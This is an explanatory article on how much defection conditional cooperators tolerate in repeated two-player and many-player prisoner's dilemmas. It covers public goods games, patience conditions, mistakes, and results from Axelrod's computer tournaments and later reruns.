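# Tolerance of defection in the prisoner's dilemma and its many-player versions

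## What is a many-player prisoner's dilemma, and what does it mean to tolerate defection?

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Defecting earns a player more whatever the other does, but both earn more when both cooperate than when both defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation usually get the credit for the game. In early 1950 they had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story about two prisoners, each of whom does better by confessing.

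Most situations that people model with the game have more than two parties. For example, lakeside residents all want clean water, but each would rather keep fertilising the garden while the neighbours hold back. In a group of any size, somebody will usually defect, on purpose or by accident, and the others have to decide how much defection to tolerate before they stop cooperating too. In many of the strategies that theorists study, this limit is a number called the strategy's tolerance. Whether a given tolerance keeps cooperation going depends on how many players defect, why they do it, and how large the group is.

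### Two players, once and repeatedly

In a two-player game, both players get R (the reward) if both cooperate and P (the punishment) if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T (the temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game as a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. With those values, defecting earns a player 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Two players who care only about their own payoffs therefore both defect, and each gets 1, though each would have gotten 3 if both had cooperated.

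Self-interest gives the players no reason to cooperate if they play only once. If they play repeatedly, defecting in one round can lose the defector cooperation in later rounds. How much that matters depends on the discount factor, δ, the weight a player gives to the next round relative to this one. δ can also be read as the probability that there is a next round, and the mathematics is almost the same. Under that reading, a game with δ = 0.9 lasts ten rounds on average.

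Suppose the partner cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever, a strategy called grim trigger. Cooperating throughout earns 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ). Defecting from the start earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating does at least as well when δ is 1/2 or more; for other payoffs the bound is (T − R)/(T − P). John Nash had already pointed out to Flood and Dresher that when the game has no fixed end, grim trigger is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

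Repetition makes cooperation possible for self-interested players but does not guarantee it. If both players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, so they have none in the round before, and so on back to the first. Permanent defection also remains an equilibrium however large δ is, because a player whose partner always defects can do no better than to defect too.

### The same dilemma with n players

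The standard many-player version is the linear public goods game. Each of n players has one unit and either puts it into a common pot or keeps it. The organiser multiplies the pot by a return factor r and shares the result equally among all n players, whether or not they contributed. If k players contribute, each contributor gains rk/n − 1 and each defector gains rk/n.

With five players and a return factor of 3, one player's choice looks like this:

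| Other players who contribute | Gain from contributing | Gain from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

Defecting earns 0.4 more in every row because a player who contributes one unit gets back only r/n of it, or 0.6, and the rest of the return goes to the other players. But if all five defect, they end up in the top row with nothing, when they could each have had 2. If only one defects, that player earns 0.4 more than under full cooperation and each of the four contributors earns 0.6 less, so the group's total falls from 10 to 8.

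The game is a dilemma for any r between 1 and n. Below 1 the pot shrinks, and players who all contribute end up worse off than if they had all kept their units; above n a player gets back more than the unit put in, and contributing is simply the better choice. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets the lower bound at 2, but full cooperation beats full defection as soon as r exceeds 1.)

Definitions of an n-player dilemma vary in strictness. The strict definition requires that defecting always earn the individual more than cooperating. *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* (Hilbe, Wu and colleagues, 2015) uses a weaker definition with three conditions: players prefer their co-players to cooperate, a defector earns more than the cooperators in the same group, and full cooperation beats full defection. These conditions include some games where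 cooperating is the better choice for the individual. With r = 6 in a group of five, for example, a defector earns one unit more than each contributor in the group but would gain 0.2 by contributing. The defector's relative advantage matters in evolutionary models, where success depends on earning more than others.

### Tolerance, and how different authors count it

A conditional cooperator starts by cooperating and continues as long as no more than t of the other n − 1 players defect. A player with t = 0 is strict and stops cooperating if even one other player defects. A player with t of 1 or more is tolerant. A player with t = n − 1 cooperates whatever the others do.

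With two players, the tolerance t can only be 0 or 1. A player with t = 0 retaliates against every defection, as Tit for Tat does by copying the partner's last move, and a player with t = 1 never retaliates. Leniency between two players therefore has to mean letting an occasional defection pass. A player can be lenient about how many others defect at once only in a group.

The literature has no common notation for tolerance. Joshi (1987), in *Evolution of cooperation by reciprocation within structured demes*, extended Tit for Tat to groups by counting cooperators. The player keeps cooperating if at least m of the opponents cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise defects. Szolnoki and Perc (2016), in *Competition of tolerant strategies in the spatial public goods game*, count defectors. Instead of retaliating, their tolerant player sits the game out for a small fixed payoff once the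 group contains i defectors. The player also pays a fee in every game to know the number of defectors, which Joshi's model does not include. *Benefits of tolerance in public goods games* (Szolnoki and Chen, 2015) presents an earlier model that works the same way, but with a single level of tolerance and H for the limit.

Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, use "tolerance" for another quantity, the number of defections, K, at which a player's record stops being good. Their players meet in changing pairs, see only each other's records, and cooperate if both records are good.

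| Source | Parameter | What it counts | What the player does past the limit | In terms of t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joshi | m | opponents who must have cooperated last round | defects | t = n − 1 − m |
| Szolnoki and Perc | i | defectors in the group at which the player withdraws | abstains | t = i − 1 |
| Clark and colleagues | K | defections on one partner's record | defects against that partner | no equivalent |

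A tolerance of 1 in a group of five corresponds to m = 3 in Joshi's notation and i = 2 in Szolnoki and Perc's. K can't be converted to t, because K counts one person's defections over a lifetime, while t counts how many people are defecting at the same moment. A strategy can be lenient in one respect and strict in the other. In Clark and colleagues' extension of their model to public goods games, a player contributes only if every current partner has a good record. Each partner may have several past defections, but the player won't contribute if even one partner has a bad record. The successful norms in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026), a study of reputation in groups of three and four, also follow a strict rule: "All good, help; one bad, halt".

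Some strategies have no cut-off. Under proportional Tit for Tat, which Hilbe and colleagues study, a player cooperates with a probability equal to the share of co-players who cooperated in the previous round, so one defector among four co-players lowers that probability to 3/4.

### Selection, stability and three kinds of threshold

Much of the work on tolerance models a population in which individuals follow different strategies and the strategies that earn more become more common. These models do not assume that players calculate their best choice. In the usual formula, a strategy's share in the next generation is its present share times its payoff divided by the average payoff. For example, a strategy used by 10 per cent of the population grows to 15 per cent if it earns 3 when the average is 2. The process can also represent imitation. In the simulations of Szolnoki and Perc, a player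 compares payoffs with a neighbour and copies one who earns one unit more about 88 per cent of the time, and one who earns one unit less about 12 per cent of the time.

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, no rare alternative can displace it. In Joshi's model, each generation of a very large population splits at random into groups that play the repeated game, and individuals leave offspring in proportion to their payoffs. Unconditional cooperators lose to defectors no matter how many cooperators there are. Strict conditional cooperators can resist defectors once they are common, because a rare defector exploits its group for one round and then meets only defection. With Axelrod's payoffs, Joshi's condition requires the game to last more than two rounds on average, whatever the group size. This is the same bound as δ > 1/2 for two players.

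Strict players have more difficulty becoming common when groups are larger. A population of defectors is stable too, and a strict player does well only in a group made up entirely of strict players. If half the population is strict, the chance that all one's co-players are strict is 1/2 in a pair and 1/16 in a group of five. Selection therefore favours strict players only once their share of the population exceeds a critical frequency. In one of Joshi's examples, a ten-round game, this frequency is about 18 per cent for groups of three. The same equations give about 3 per cent for pairs and 44 per cent for groups of five.

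Joshi calls this share a "threshold frequency", but "threshold" has at least two other meanings in the literature. It can mean the limit in a player's strategy, which is the tolerance t. It can also mean the production threshold, the number of contributors needed to produce a public good, which is part of the game whatever strategies people use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of 25 voters who all support the same proposal, of whom 13 must vote for it to pass. A player who sees exactly 12 others voting does better by voting, so defecting is not always the better choice. Twelve people can stay at home without harming the proposal, yet a voter with a tolerance of 0 would stop cooperating if even one did. The encyclopedia uses t for the number of votes needed from others, and Joshi's m is part of the strategy, but in what follows m always means the production threshold.

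### Why players defect

Different kinds of players can defect. A permanent defector, which economists call a "bad type" or a "commitment type", defects in every round whatever the others do. One such player in a group of strict conditional cooperators ends cooperation after the first round. If the others tolerate one defector, cooperation survives, but the defector benefits from their contributions without contributing. In the five-player game above, the defector earns 2.4 a round and each of the four contributors earns 1.4.

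A player who means to cooperate may defect by mistake, or the others may misread what happened. If each player slips in 1 per cent of rounds, a group of five will see its first slip after about twenty rounds on average, and a group of fifty after two or three. Strict players would then stop cooperating, even though no one meant to defect. Clark and colleagues include such errors in their model by sometimes recording cooperation as defection. With any fixed K, nearly all players end up with bad records if they live long enough.

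Other players defect because they have worked out that they won't be punished. In a group of five where everyone else tolerates one defector, the fifth player can get 2.4 every round instead of 2 by defecting. Clark and colleagues find the same weakness when K is high, because a player with a clean record can defect safely until the count comes near the limit.

Lowering the tolerance changes what a calculating player does, but with a permanent defector or somebody who slipped, it only makes the others stop contributing sooner. The right tolerance is hard to choose because players usually see only a missing contribution and can't tell which kind of defector is responsible. One defector can also affect what another does. If a permanent defector has already used up a tolerance of 1, any further defection exceeds the limit, so a calculating player has a reason to keep contributing.

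### Retaliation in a group hits the wrong people

In a two-player game, a player who answers defection with defection harms only the person who defected. In a public goods game, players can retaliate only by withholding contributions, and each unit withheld lowers the payoff of every other player by r/n, whether or not that player defected.

In the five-player game with one defector, the defector earns 2.4 and the four contributors earn 1.4 each. If one contributor retaliates by defecting, the original defector falls to 1.8 and the three remaining contributors fall to 0.8 each. Those three lose 1.8 in total, while the original defector loses 0.6. The retaliator's payoff rises to 1.8, and an observer would find it hard to distinguish this player from a free-rider.

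This matters because the other contributors also stop once there are more defectors than they tolerate. Suppose the four contributors tolerate 0, 1, 2 and 3 defectors respectively. The strictest stops after the first round because of the defector. That makes two defectors, so the player who tolerates one stops, which makes three, and so on until nobody contributes in the fifth round. If the strictest player had tolerated one defector, all four would have gone on contributing indefinitely.

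Several authors give this as the main reason reciprocity does not scale. *When Punishment Pays* argues that reciprocity solves the problem in pairs but breaks down in larger groups, where nobody can retaliate against one defector without further damaging the group's cooperation. Henrich and Boyd (2001) report that in models of the repeated n-person dilemma, cooperation is unlikely in groups of more than about ten unless the members are close relatives.

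One remedy is to let players respond to individuals outside the group game. Hauser, Hendriks and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Think global, act local* with groups averaging 39 people. After every round of a public goods game, each participant played a two-person prisoner's dilemma with each of two neighbours. Participants cooperated less with neighbours who had contributed little to the common pot, and low contributors raised their contributions when both neighbours defected against them.

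## How many defectors can a group carry before cooperating stops paying?

Without the side games that Hauser and colleagues added, two conditions limit how many defectors a group can carry. The contributors must do better than they would if everyone defected, and each must have a reason not to defect.

The first limit is the point at which contributors do no better than if nobody contributed. In a linear public goods game with ten players and a return factor of 3, k contributors earn 3k/10 − 1 each, compared with 0 if nobody contributes. Four contributors earn 0.2 each, while three lose 0.1 each, so the group can carry at most six defectors. With a return factor of 1.5, it could carry only three. In general, with n players and a return factor of r, k must exceed n/r, so more than 1/r of the members must contribute, whatever the group's size.

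### How patient the contributors must be

Suppose that t of the n players are permanent defectors, and that the other n − t are conditional cooperators whose tolerance is exactly t. One more defection will then end cooperation for good. A contributor who stays in earns r(n − t)/n − 1 in every round, which adds up to

(r(n − t)/n − 1) / (1 − δ).

A contributor who defects earns r(n − t − 1)/n in that round. From the next round on, nobody contributes and the payoff is 0. Staying in is at least as good when the first total is no smaller than the second, which rearranges to

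δ ≥ (n − r) / (r(n − t − 1)).

With ten players and r = 3, the condition gives these values:

| Permanent defectors (t) | Each contributor earns per round | Each defector earns per round | Minimum δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | – | 0.26 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.78 |
| 7 | −0.1 | 0.9 | none |

A contributor always gains 0.7 by defecting for one round, but has less to lose in later rounds when there are fewer contributors. If δ is the chance of another round, cooperation can survive six defectors only if the game lasts at least 4.5 rounds on average. With seven defectors, the minimum δ would be 1.17, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1. The minimum δ is below 1 only if n − t exceeds n/r, so a group that fails the first test cannot sustain cooperation, however patient its members are.

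The political theorist Michael Taylor worked out this condition for n-player dilemmas in general in *The Possibility of Cooperation* (1987), a revision of *Anarchy and Cooperation* (1976). Taylor's players use the same group version of Tit for Tat as Joshi's. For the linear game with no permanent defectors, Taylor gets (n − r)/((n − 1)r), which is the formula above with t = 0. Putting the same payoffs into Taylor's condition for a subgroup of cooperators gives the version with t.

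When everyone's tolerance is used up, a single defection permanently ends cooperation among Taylor's players, even though their strategy doesn't call for permanent punishment. Suppose one of ten strict players defects once and then returns to contributing, just as the other nine stop in response. Each of the nine has now seen eight others defect, so they keep defecting in the next round, and the player who returned has seen nine defect and stops contributing too. In a pair, Tit for Tat would at least have the two players taking turns cooperating.

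Taylor finds the threat of eternal punishment implausible and also considers players who stop contributing for a set number of rounds and then start again. Shorter punishments require more patience. In the ten-player group with no permanent defectors, one round of punishment deters defection if δ is at least 0.35, because the defector gains 0.7 now and loses 2 in the next round. With three permanent defectors, one round deters defection only if δ is at least 0.64. With six, a contributor who defects loses only 0.2 per round of punishment, so the punishment has to last at least four rounds, and even then δ must be at least about 0.95.

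### Larger groups do not always need more patience

If r stays at 3 and nobody is a permanent defector, the minimum δ rises from 0.17 in a group of five to 0.26 in a group of ten and 0.32 in a group of fifty, but never exceeds 1/3. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in multiplayer dilemmas*, note this rise in linear public goods games but warn against treating it as a general rule, since in some standard models of competing firms the minimum falls as the group grows. The direction of the change also depends on what stays fixed. If each contribution returned 0.3 to every member whatever the group's size, r would be 15 in a group of fifty and the minimum δ would fall to about 0.05.

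Permanent defectors don't change the minimum δ much if they make up a constant share of the group. With r = 3 and a tenth of the players defecting, it approaches 0.37 as the group grows. So calculating players can have good reason to contribute in a group of any size if their tolerance matches the number of defectors exactly, though this becomes difficult in large groups.

### When the tolerance is too high or too low

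If there are fewer permanent defectors than the contributors tolerate, a contributor can defect without consequence. Taylor shows that full cooperation is then never an equilibrium, whatever the discount factor δ. Suppose there are no permanent defectors and all ten players have a tolerance of 3. The first to defect gets 2.7 a round instead of 2, the second gets 2.4 instead of 1.7 and the third gets 2.1 instead of 1.4. A fourth defector would end cooperation, so the other seven have reason to keep contributing if δ is at least 0.39. The tolerance has created three free-riders and reduced the group's total gain from 20 to 14 a round.

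There are 120 ways to choose the three free-riders from ten players, and each is an equilibrium. Everyone would rather be one of the three free-riders, who earn 2.1, than one of the seven contributors, who earn 1.1. Each player therefore has a reason to commit early and visibly to defecting, so that the others have to contribute. Taylor compares this to the game of Chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way, and thinks the theory can't be used to predict who will. Other writers had predicted a scramble in which no group of the right size would form. Taylor replies that this doesn't follow either, since enough cautious players might settle for contributing.

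The free-riders, too, gain from tolerance only up to a point. With three defectors, they earn slightly more than the 2 they would earn if everyone cooperated. With four, they earn 1.8, so even the free-riders would be better off in a strict group where everyone contributes.

A tolerance that is too low does damage faster. If there are four permanent defectors and the other six players tolerate only three, the six earn 0.8 each in the first round and nothing after that. With a tolerance of 4, they could have earned 0.8 in every round, and would have had reason to keep contributing at any δ above 0.47. If the six know that cooperation will collapse, they won't contribute even in the first round, since any one of them could earn 1.5 by defecting while the other five contribute.

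Players in the same group can also differ in their tolerance. Taylor points out that full cooperation can survive some tolerant players so long as at least two are strict. With only one, that player could defect and the tolerant ones would keep cooperating. If two of the ten are strict and eight have a tolerance of 1, any defection makes at least one strict player stop cooperating. That takes the number of defectors past the other eight's limit, and cooperation is over by the third round. Because the collapse takes a round longer than if everyone were strict, δ has to be about 0.48 instead of 0.26.

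Players who contribute unconditionally make defection more tempting, since they go on contributing after the others have stopped. Suppose the ten-player group has three permanent defectors and seven contributors. If all seven are conditional cooperators, δ must be at least 0.39 for cooperation to pay. If two of the seven contribute whatever happens, a new defector still gets 0.6 a round after the others stop, and δ must be at least 0.58. Taylor finds that in the linear game the incentive to cooperate depends on the number of conditional cooperators, not the total number of contributors. With 100 players, r = 5 and δ = 0.9, Taylor's formula gives a minimum of 23 conditional cooperators.

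### When nobody knows how many defectors to expect

All of this assumes that the players know how many permanent defectors there are. Suppose instead that each player has a 10 per cent chance of being one. In a group of five, the chance that a player meets no permanent defectors is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. In a group of fifty it is 0.9⁴⁹, or about 0.6 per cent, so strict players would almost always stop cooperating after the first round, even though they would have plenty of reason to continue if everyone else cooperated.

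On average, 4.9 of the other 49 players are permanent defectors, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of each possible number. A higher tolerance t makes cooperation more likely to continue. It also makes it more likely that fewer than t of the others are permanent defectors, in which case a contributor can defect without consequences.

| Tolerance (t) in a group of 50 | Chance that at most t others are permanent defectors | Chance that fewer than t are |
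|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 0% |
| 2 | 12% | 4% |
| 4 | 45% | 26% |
| 5 | 63% | 45% |
| 6 | 79% | 63% |
| 8 | 95% | 89% |
| 10 | 99% | 98% |

The difference between the last two columns is the chance that the tolerance is exactly right, meaning that cooperation survives the permanent defectors but wouldn't survive one more defection. This chance peaks at about 18 per cent, at a tolerance of 4 or 5. With a tolerance of 8, cooperation nearly always survives the permanent defectors, but in 89 per cent of cases a calculating player could join them without losing anything. Cooperation can end by accident under a strict rule, while a lenient rule invites exploitation. Flache (2020), in *Rational Exploitation of the Core by the Periphery?*, describes the same dilemma for groups that can't tell deliberate defection from bad luck, where too little leniency leads to needless punishment and too much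 encourages people to see what they can get away with.

Contributors in larger groups can set a lower tolerance and still be likely to stay within it, because the share of permanent defectors varies less. For a 95 per cent chance, they must tolerate about 16 per cent of the others in a group of fifty, but only about 12 per cent in a group of 500. But the number of defectors is less likely to match the tolerance exactly in a larger group. In a group of 1,000, the chance of an exact match is at most about 4 per cent.

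Setting the tolerance to the number of players who defect in the first round would work if all of them were permanent defectors. But if players know that the group will accept whoever defects in that round, every calculating player wants to defect then, and the group is back in Taylor's game of Chicken. Models of large populations deal directly with the harder question of what players should do when they can't find out the number of permanent defectors.

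### Mistakes shorten cooperation but also deter free-riders

Players can count permanent defectors once, but the number of mistakes changes from round to round. *Behavioral Mistakes Support Cooperation in an N-Person Repeated Public Goods Game* (Choi and Huhh, 2021) models conditional cooperators who each have a small probability of failing to contribute in any round. Players see only the number of contributions, and cooperation continues until the number of mistakes in one round exceeds their tolerance.

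With a 1 per cent chance of a slip and δ = 0.9, the formula in Choi and Huhh gives an average of 5.4 rounds of cooperation for ten strict players and 2.2 for fifty, compared with ten rounds if nobody made mistakes. A little tolerance restores most of the lost cooperation. The group of ten cooperates for 9.6 rounds with a tolerance of 1, and the group of fifty for 8.9 rounds with a tolerance of 2.

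Mistakes can also remove the advantage of exploiting a tolerant group. A player who always defects uses up one unit of the tolerance, so it takes fewer slips by the others to end cooperation. In a group of ten with r = 3, δ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 1, a player earns a total of 27 by always defecting and 20 by contributing if nobody makes mistakes. If contributors slip 1 per cent of the time, always defecting earns about 15 and contributing about 19. The free-rider does well until somebody else misses a contribution, which happens after about eleven rounds on average if the game lasts that long.

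This protection works only if the tolerance is close to the number of slips the group can expect. If the ten players raise their tolerance from 1 to 2, defecting becomes the better choice again, because two of the nine others would have to slip in the same round before the free-rider lost anything. Defecting is also better when slips are too rare or too common. At a tolerance of 1, contributors must slip in at least about 0.5 per cent of rounds for contributing to be better than free-riding, and above about 19 per cent cooperation breaks down so quickly that defecting is better again. Choi and Huhh prove that each level of tolerance has such a range of slip rates when δ is high enough, and that the range moves upwards as the tolerance increases. They mainly study which rules can persist in an evolving population, but the same payoffs apply to a player who calculates which choice is best.

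The range offers less help to very large groups. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, consider groups in which each player's action goes wrong independently with some fixed probability. They note that if nobody made mistakes, one bit of information per round, whether anybody defected, could support cooperation among any number of players. Mistakes prevent this in large groups because one player's choice hardly ever changes that bit. Raising the tolerance doesn't solve the problem. If the group punishes everyone whenever the number of good outcomes falls below some limit, then as the group grows, the chance that one player's defection triggers the punishment shrinks relative to the chance that it happens anyway. A limit so lenient that punishment almost never happens avoids this, but then the threat is weak unless the players care enormously about the distant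 future. They prove that for collective punishment to support cooperation, the expected number of rounds, 1/(1 − δ), would have to grow exponentially with group size. They treat this as ruling out collective punishment in large groups for practical purposes.

### Tolerating some players and not others

The political scientist Jonathan Bendor and the economist Dilip Mookherjee reached a related conclusion much earlier, in *Institutional Structure and the Logic of Ongoing Collective Action* (1987). They found that conditional cooperation works if everyone can see exactly how individual choices produce the group's results, but quickly loses its value when they can't. They favoured a mixed arrangement in which small subunits rely on reciprocity and a central authority provides individual incentives.

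Flache models a group without a central authority. Members of a well-connected core can see one another's contributions, but the other members' efforts show up only in the group's total, which is unreliable. If the core responds to that total, it will sometimes punish everyone for an accident. It can instead make its contributions depend only on what other core members do. Outsiders can then defect any number of times without ending cooperation, and the core no longer stops work by mistake, but a core member's deliberate defection still ends cooperation. Flache's example is a local energy initiative whose organisers could suspend their work each time too few residents came to a meeting, which might do more harm than the residents' absence. In the model, letting the outsiders free-ride gives higher payoffs than requiring everyone to contribute if accidents are frequent enough and the outsiders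 are few enough.

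## What did computer tournaments show about forgiving defection?

The players discussed so far have mostly faced partners who follow the same kind of rule as they do. In 1979 Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play the repeated two-player game, to see which rules do well against a mixture. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod 1984) reports on that tournament and a larger one that followed. Tit for Tat won both. A more forgiving rule would have won the first if anyone had entered it, but it came only 24th in the second.

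### Why Tit for Tat won

Fourteen programs entered the first tournament, and Axelrod added Random, which cooperated or defected with equal probability. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Axelrod ran the tournament five times to average out luck. The program with the most total points won, so a program didn't need to outscore any particular opponent. Two programs that always cooperated with each other would each get 600 points, and two that always defected would each get 200.

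Tit for Tat, which the psychologist Anatol Rapoport had submitted, averaged 504 points a match. The next seven places went to programs that also never defected first, or did so only in the last two rounds. Axelrod called all of these "nice". These eight scored about 600 against one another, so their order depended on how they did against the other seven. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, give the score of every match (this Rapoport is Amnon, not Anatol). Their figures allow a comparison between Tit for Tat and the economist James Friedman's entry, which was grim trigger:

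| Opponent | Tit for Tat's score | Grim trigger's score |
|---|---|---|
| Downing | 597 | 207 |
| Graaskamp | 597 | 307 |
| An anonymous entry | 359 | 489 |
| Random | 441 | 598 |
| Average over all 15 matches | 504 | 473 |

Downing's program defected in the first two rounds and then tried cooperating. Tit for Tat had returned to full cooperation with it by the fourth round, while grim trigger never cooperated with it again. Graaskamp's program defected once as a test after 50 rounds, and again Tit for Tat returned to cooperation while grim trigger did not. Tit for Tat scored 680 more points than grim trigger in these two matches. Grim trigger scored 287 more than Tit for Tat against the anonymous entry and Random, because returning to cooperation gains nothing when the other program doesn't respond to it.

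### Tit for Two Tats, before and after people knew about it

Tit for Two Tats defects only after its opponent defects twice in a row. Axelrod had sent it to prospective entrants as a sample program, and later found that it would have won the first tournament.

Tit for Two Tats' main advantage was that it could ignore an isolated defection. An entry called Joss played Tit for Tat but also defected 10 per cent of the time after its partner had cooperated. *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Hofstadter, 1983) describes its match with Tit for Tat. One surprise defection set off a long exchange of alternating retaliations, and the next led to permanent mutual defection. Tit for Tat got 225 points and Joss got 230. Tit for Two Tats would have let nearly all of Joss's defections pass and earned about 540. Its tolerance would have lost it points against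 Random, from which it could expect about 375 to Tit for Tat's 450.

Axelrod sent everyone who entered the second tournament an analysis of the first, including the finding about Tit for Two Tats. The second tournament had 62 entries from six countries, plus Random. Players did not know how long a match would last, so they couldn't plan to defect in the final rounds. Anatol Rapoport entered Tit for Tat again and won again. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered Tit for Two Tats.

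Two other entries were well suited to exploiting Tit for Two Tats. Tester defected in the first round. If its partner ever retaliated, it went back to cooperating and played Tit for Tat for the rest of the match. Otherwise it soon settled into defecting every other round. Tit for Two Tats never retaliated, because Tester never defected twice in a row. Once the alternation began, Tester averaged 4 points a round and Tit for Two Tats averaged 1.5. Tranquilizer cooperated for a dozen rounds or more and then began to slip in single defections, up to a quarter of the time. At that rate it would earn 3.5 points a round against Tit for Two Tats, which would get 2.25.

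Neither program did well overall, and Tester finished 46th, but lenient entries lost points against them that Tit for Tat kept. Axelrod thought some entrants had learned from the first tournament to be nice and forgiving, while others had learned to take advantage of people who were. When everyone knows how much defection will be tolerated, players have a reason to defect up to that limit, as Taylor found for groups.

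### Letting successful programs multiply

Axelrod also calculated what would happen if successful programs became more common. In this "ecological" simulation, each program's share of the next generation depended on its score against the current mix of programs, as in the selection models described earlier. Axelrod already had the score for every pairing, so he didn't need to run new matches.

Weak programs died out first, which hurt the programs that exploited them. Harrington, the only entry in the top fifteen that was not nice, grew for about 200 generations. Then the programs it exploited became scarce, and it had disappeared by the thousandth generation. Tit for Tat was the most common program by then and was still growing faster than any other.

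The rerun only changes how common each of 63 existing programs is, so it can't show whether Tit for Tat would hold out against a program that nobody had submitted. Hofstadter reports Axelrod's proof that defectors cannot invade a population of established reciprocators, and concludes that cooperation is then permanent. But cooperation can still break down if players who always cooperate spread first. In a population where everyone plays Tit for Tat without mistakes, a player who always cooperates earns the same 3 points a round as everyone else, so such players can become more common by chance. Once there are enough of them, defectors can thrive by exploiting them. Showing that a rule is stable therefore requires considering every alternative, including rules that do no better at first, and not just the programs entered in a tournament.

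### How much the ranking depends on the field

The first tournament's result depended partly on its format. Rapoport and colleagues divided its 15 programs into three groups of five in every possible way and sent each group's winner to a final. Tit for Tat won only 11 per cent of these contests, while an entry by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi won 30 per cent. This is weaker evidence against Tit for Tat than it looks. Nice programs won 99.7 per cent of the contests, and their total scores against one another differed by at most five points in almost 4,800. The two programs that won most often gained their few extra points by defecting in the last two rounds, which was possible only because everyone knew that matches lasted 200 rounds.

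Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the original code running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for Tat won 63 per cent of the repetitions, and Otto Borufsen's program won another 31 per cent. Borufsen's program plays like Tit for Tat but is more forgiving and can escape alternating retaliation and mutual defection. Every 25 rounds it also checks whether the partner seems to be playing at random or defecting most of the time, and if so it starts defecting.

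Danny Champion's program, which had come second in the original tournament, fell to 12th in the reruns. After 25 rounds it retaliates only if the partner has cooperated less than 60 per cent of the time, and even then not always. Knight and colleagues found a bug in the code but couldn't tell whether it had affected the program's original placing.

Champion's partners could have defected much of the time, but few did. The programs cooperated in 75 per cent of all rounds, which Knight and colleagues attribute to entrants who had read about Tit for Tat and wrote programs to get along with it. When the researchers added between one and four outside strategies, in every possible combination, Tit for Tat still won between 61 and 85 per cent of the time. When they added all 209 at once, the best original entry, Borufsen's, came 16th. Learning algorithms had trained eleven of the top fifteen, and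 these cooperated with strong opponents and exploited weak ones. In *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), Tit for Tat did not win once in 50,000 repetitions of a tournament with 176 strategies.

In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran about 45,600 tournaments, each with 3 to 195 randomly chosen strategies. No strategy did well in every kind of tournament. The study measured forgiveness by how often a strategy cooperated right after its partner had exploited it. More forgiving strategies tended to finish lower. In matches of fixed length without mistakes, its regression predicts that a strategy that always forgives will finish about 30 per cent of the table below an otherwise identical one that never does. Still, many winners forgave about half the time.

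### Why some forgiveness pays when players make mistakes

Axelrod's tournaments had no accidental moves. If players can make them, Tit for Tat has trouble even with a copy of itself. After one accidental defection, the two players take turns defecting and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3. A second accident may restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. In the long run, the pair spends a quarter of its time in each of the four possible outcomes and averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points a round, however rare the accidents are. Two players using Tit for Two Tats would ignore nearly every accident and average about 2.99 if each made one in 1 per cent of rounds.

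Tit for Two Tats's tolerance also makes it easy to exploit, since a partner who defects every other round gets 4 points a round. Forgiving at random avoids this problem. Generous Tit for Tat always answers cooperation with cooperation and forgives a defection with a fixed probability g. A partner who defects once and then cooperates again gains 2 points, but in the next round gets 0 instead of 3 with probability 1 − g. The defection brings no net gain as long as 3(1 − g) is at least 2, so g can be as high as 1/3. At that level, a slip between two such players leads to only two further defections on average. Constant defection earns 1 + 4g, or about 2.3 points a round, which is less than the 3 points from steady cooperation.

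Generous strategies can do well even when players make no mistakes. When Knight and colleagues added the entries from another well-known tournament to Axelrod's field, a generous strategy came first, Generous Tit for Tat with g = 1/3 came third, and Tit for Tat came fourth.

In larger fields, mistakes do not always favour the most lenient rules. Knight and colleagues reran Axelrod's second tournament with a 1 per cent chance that any move would be reversed. The cooperation rate fell from 75 to 65 per cent, and Borufsen's program came tenth, ahead of Tit for Tat. The winner cooperated in 61 per cent of rounds, compared with 70 per cent for Tit for Tat. Knight and colleagues point out that the comparison is a little unfair, since the entrants would have written different programs if they had known that moves could be reversed.

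*A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the study by Glynatsi and colleagues, ranked Tit for Two Tats third of 195 strategies in noisy tournaments. The chance of a reversed move in these tournaments could be anything from 0 to 1, and Tit for Two Tats owed its rank to those where the chance was above one half, so that most moves were reversed. In tournaments with less noise than that, it dropped out of the top fifteen, and grim trigger came fourth.

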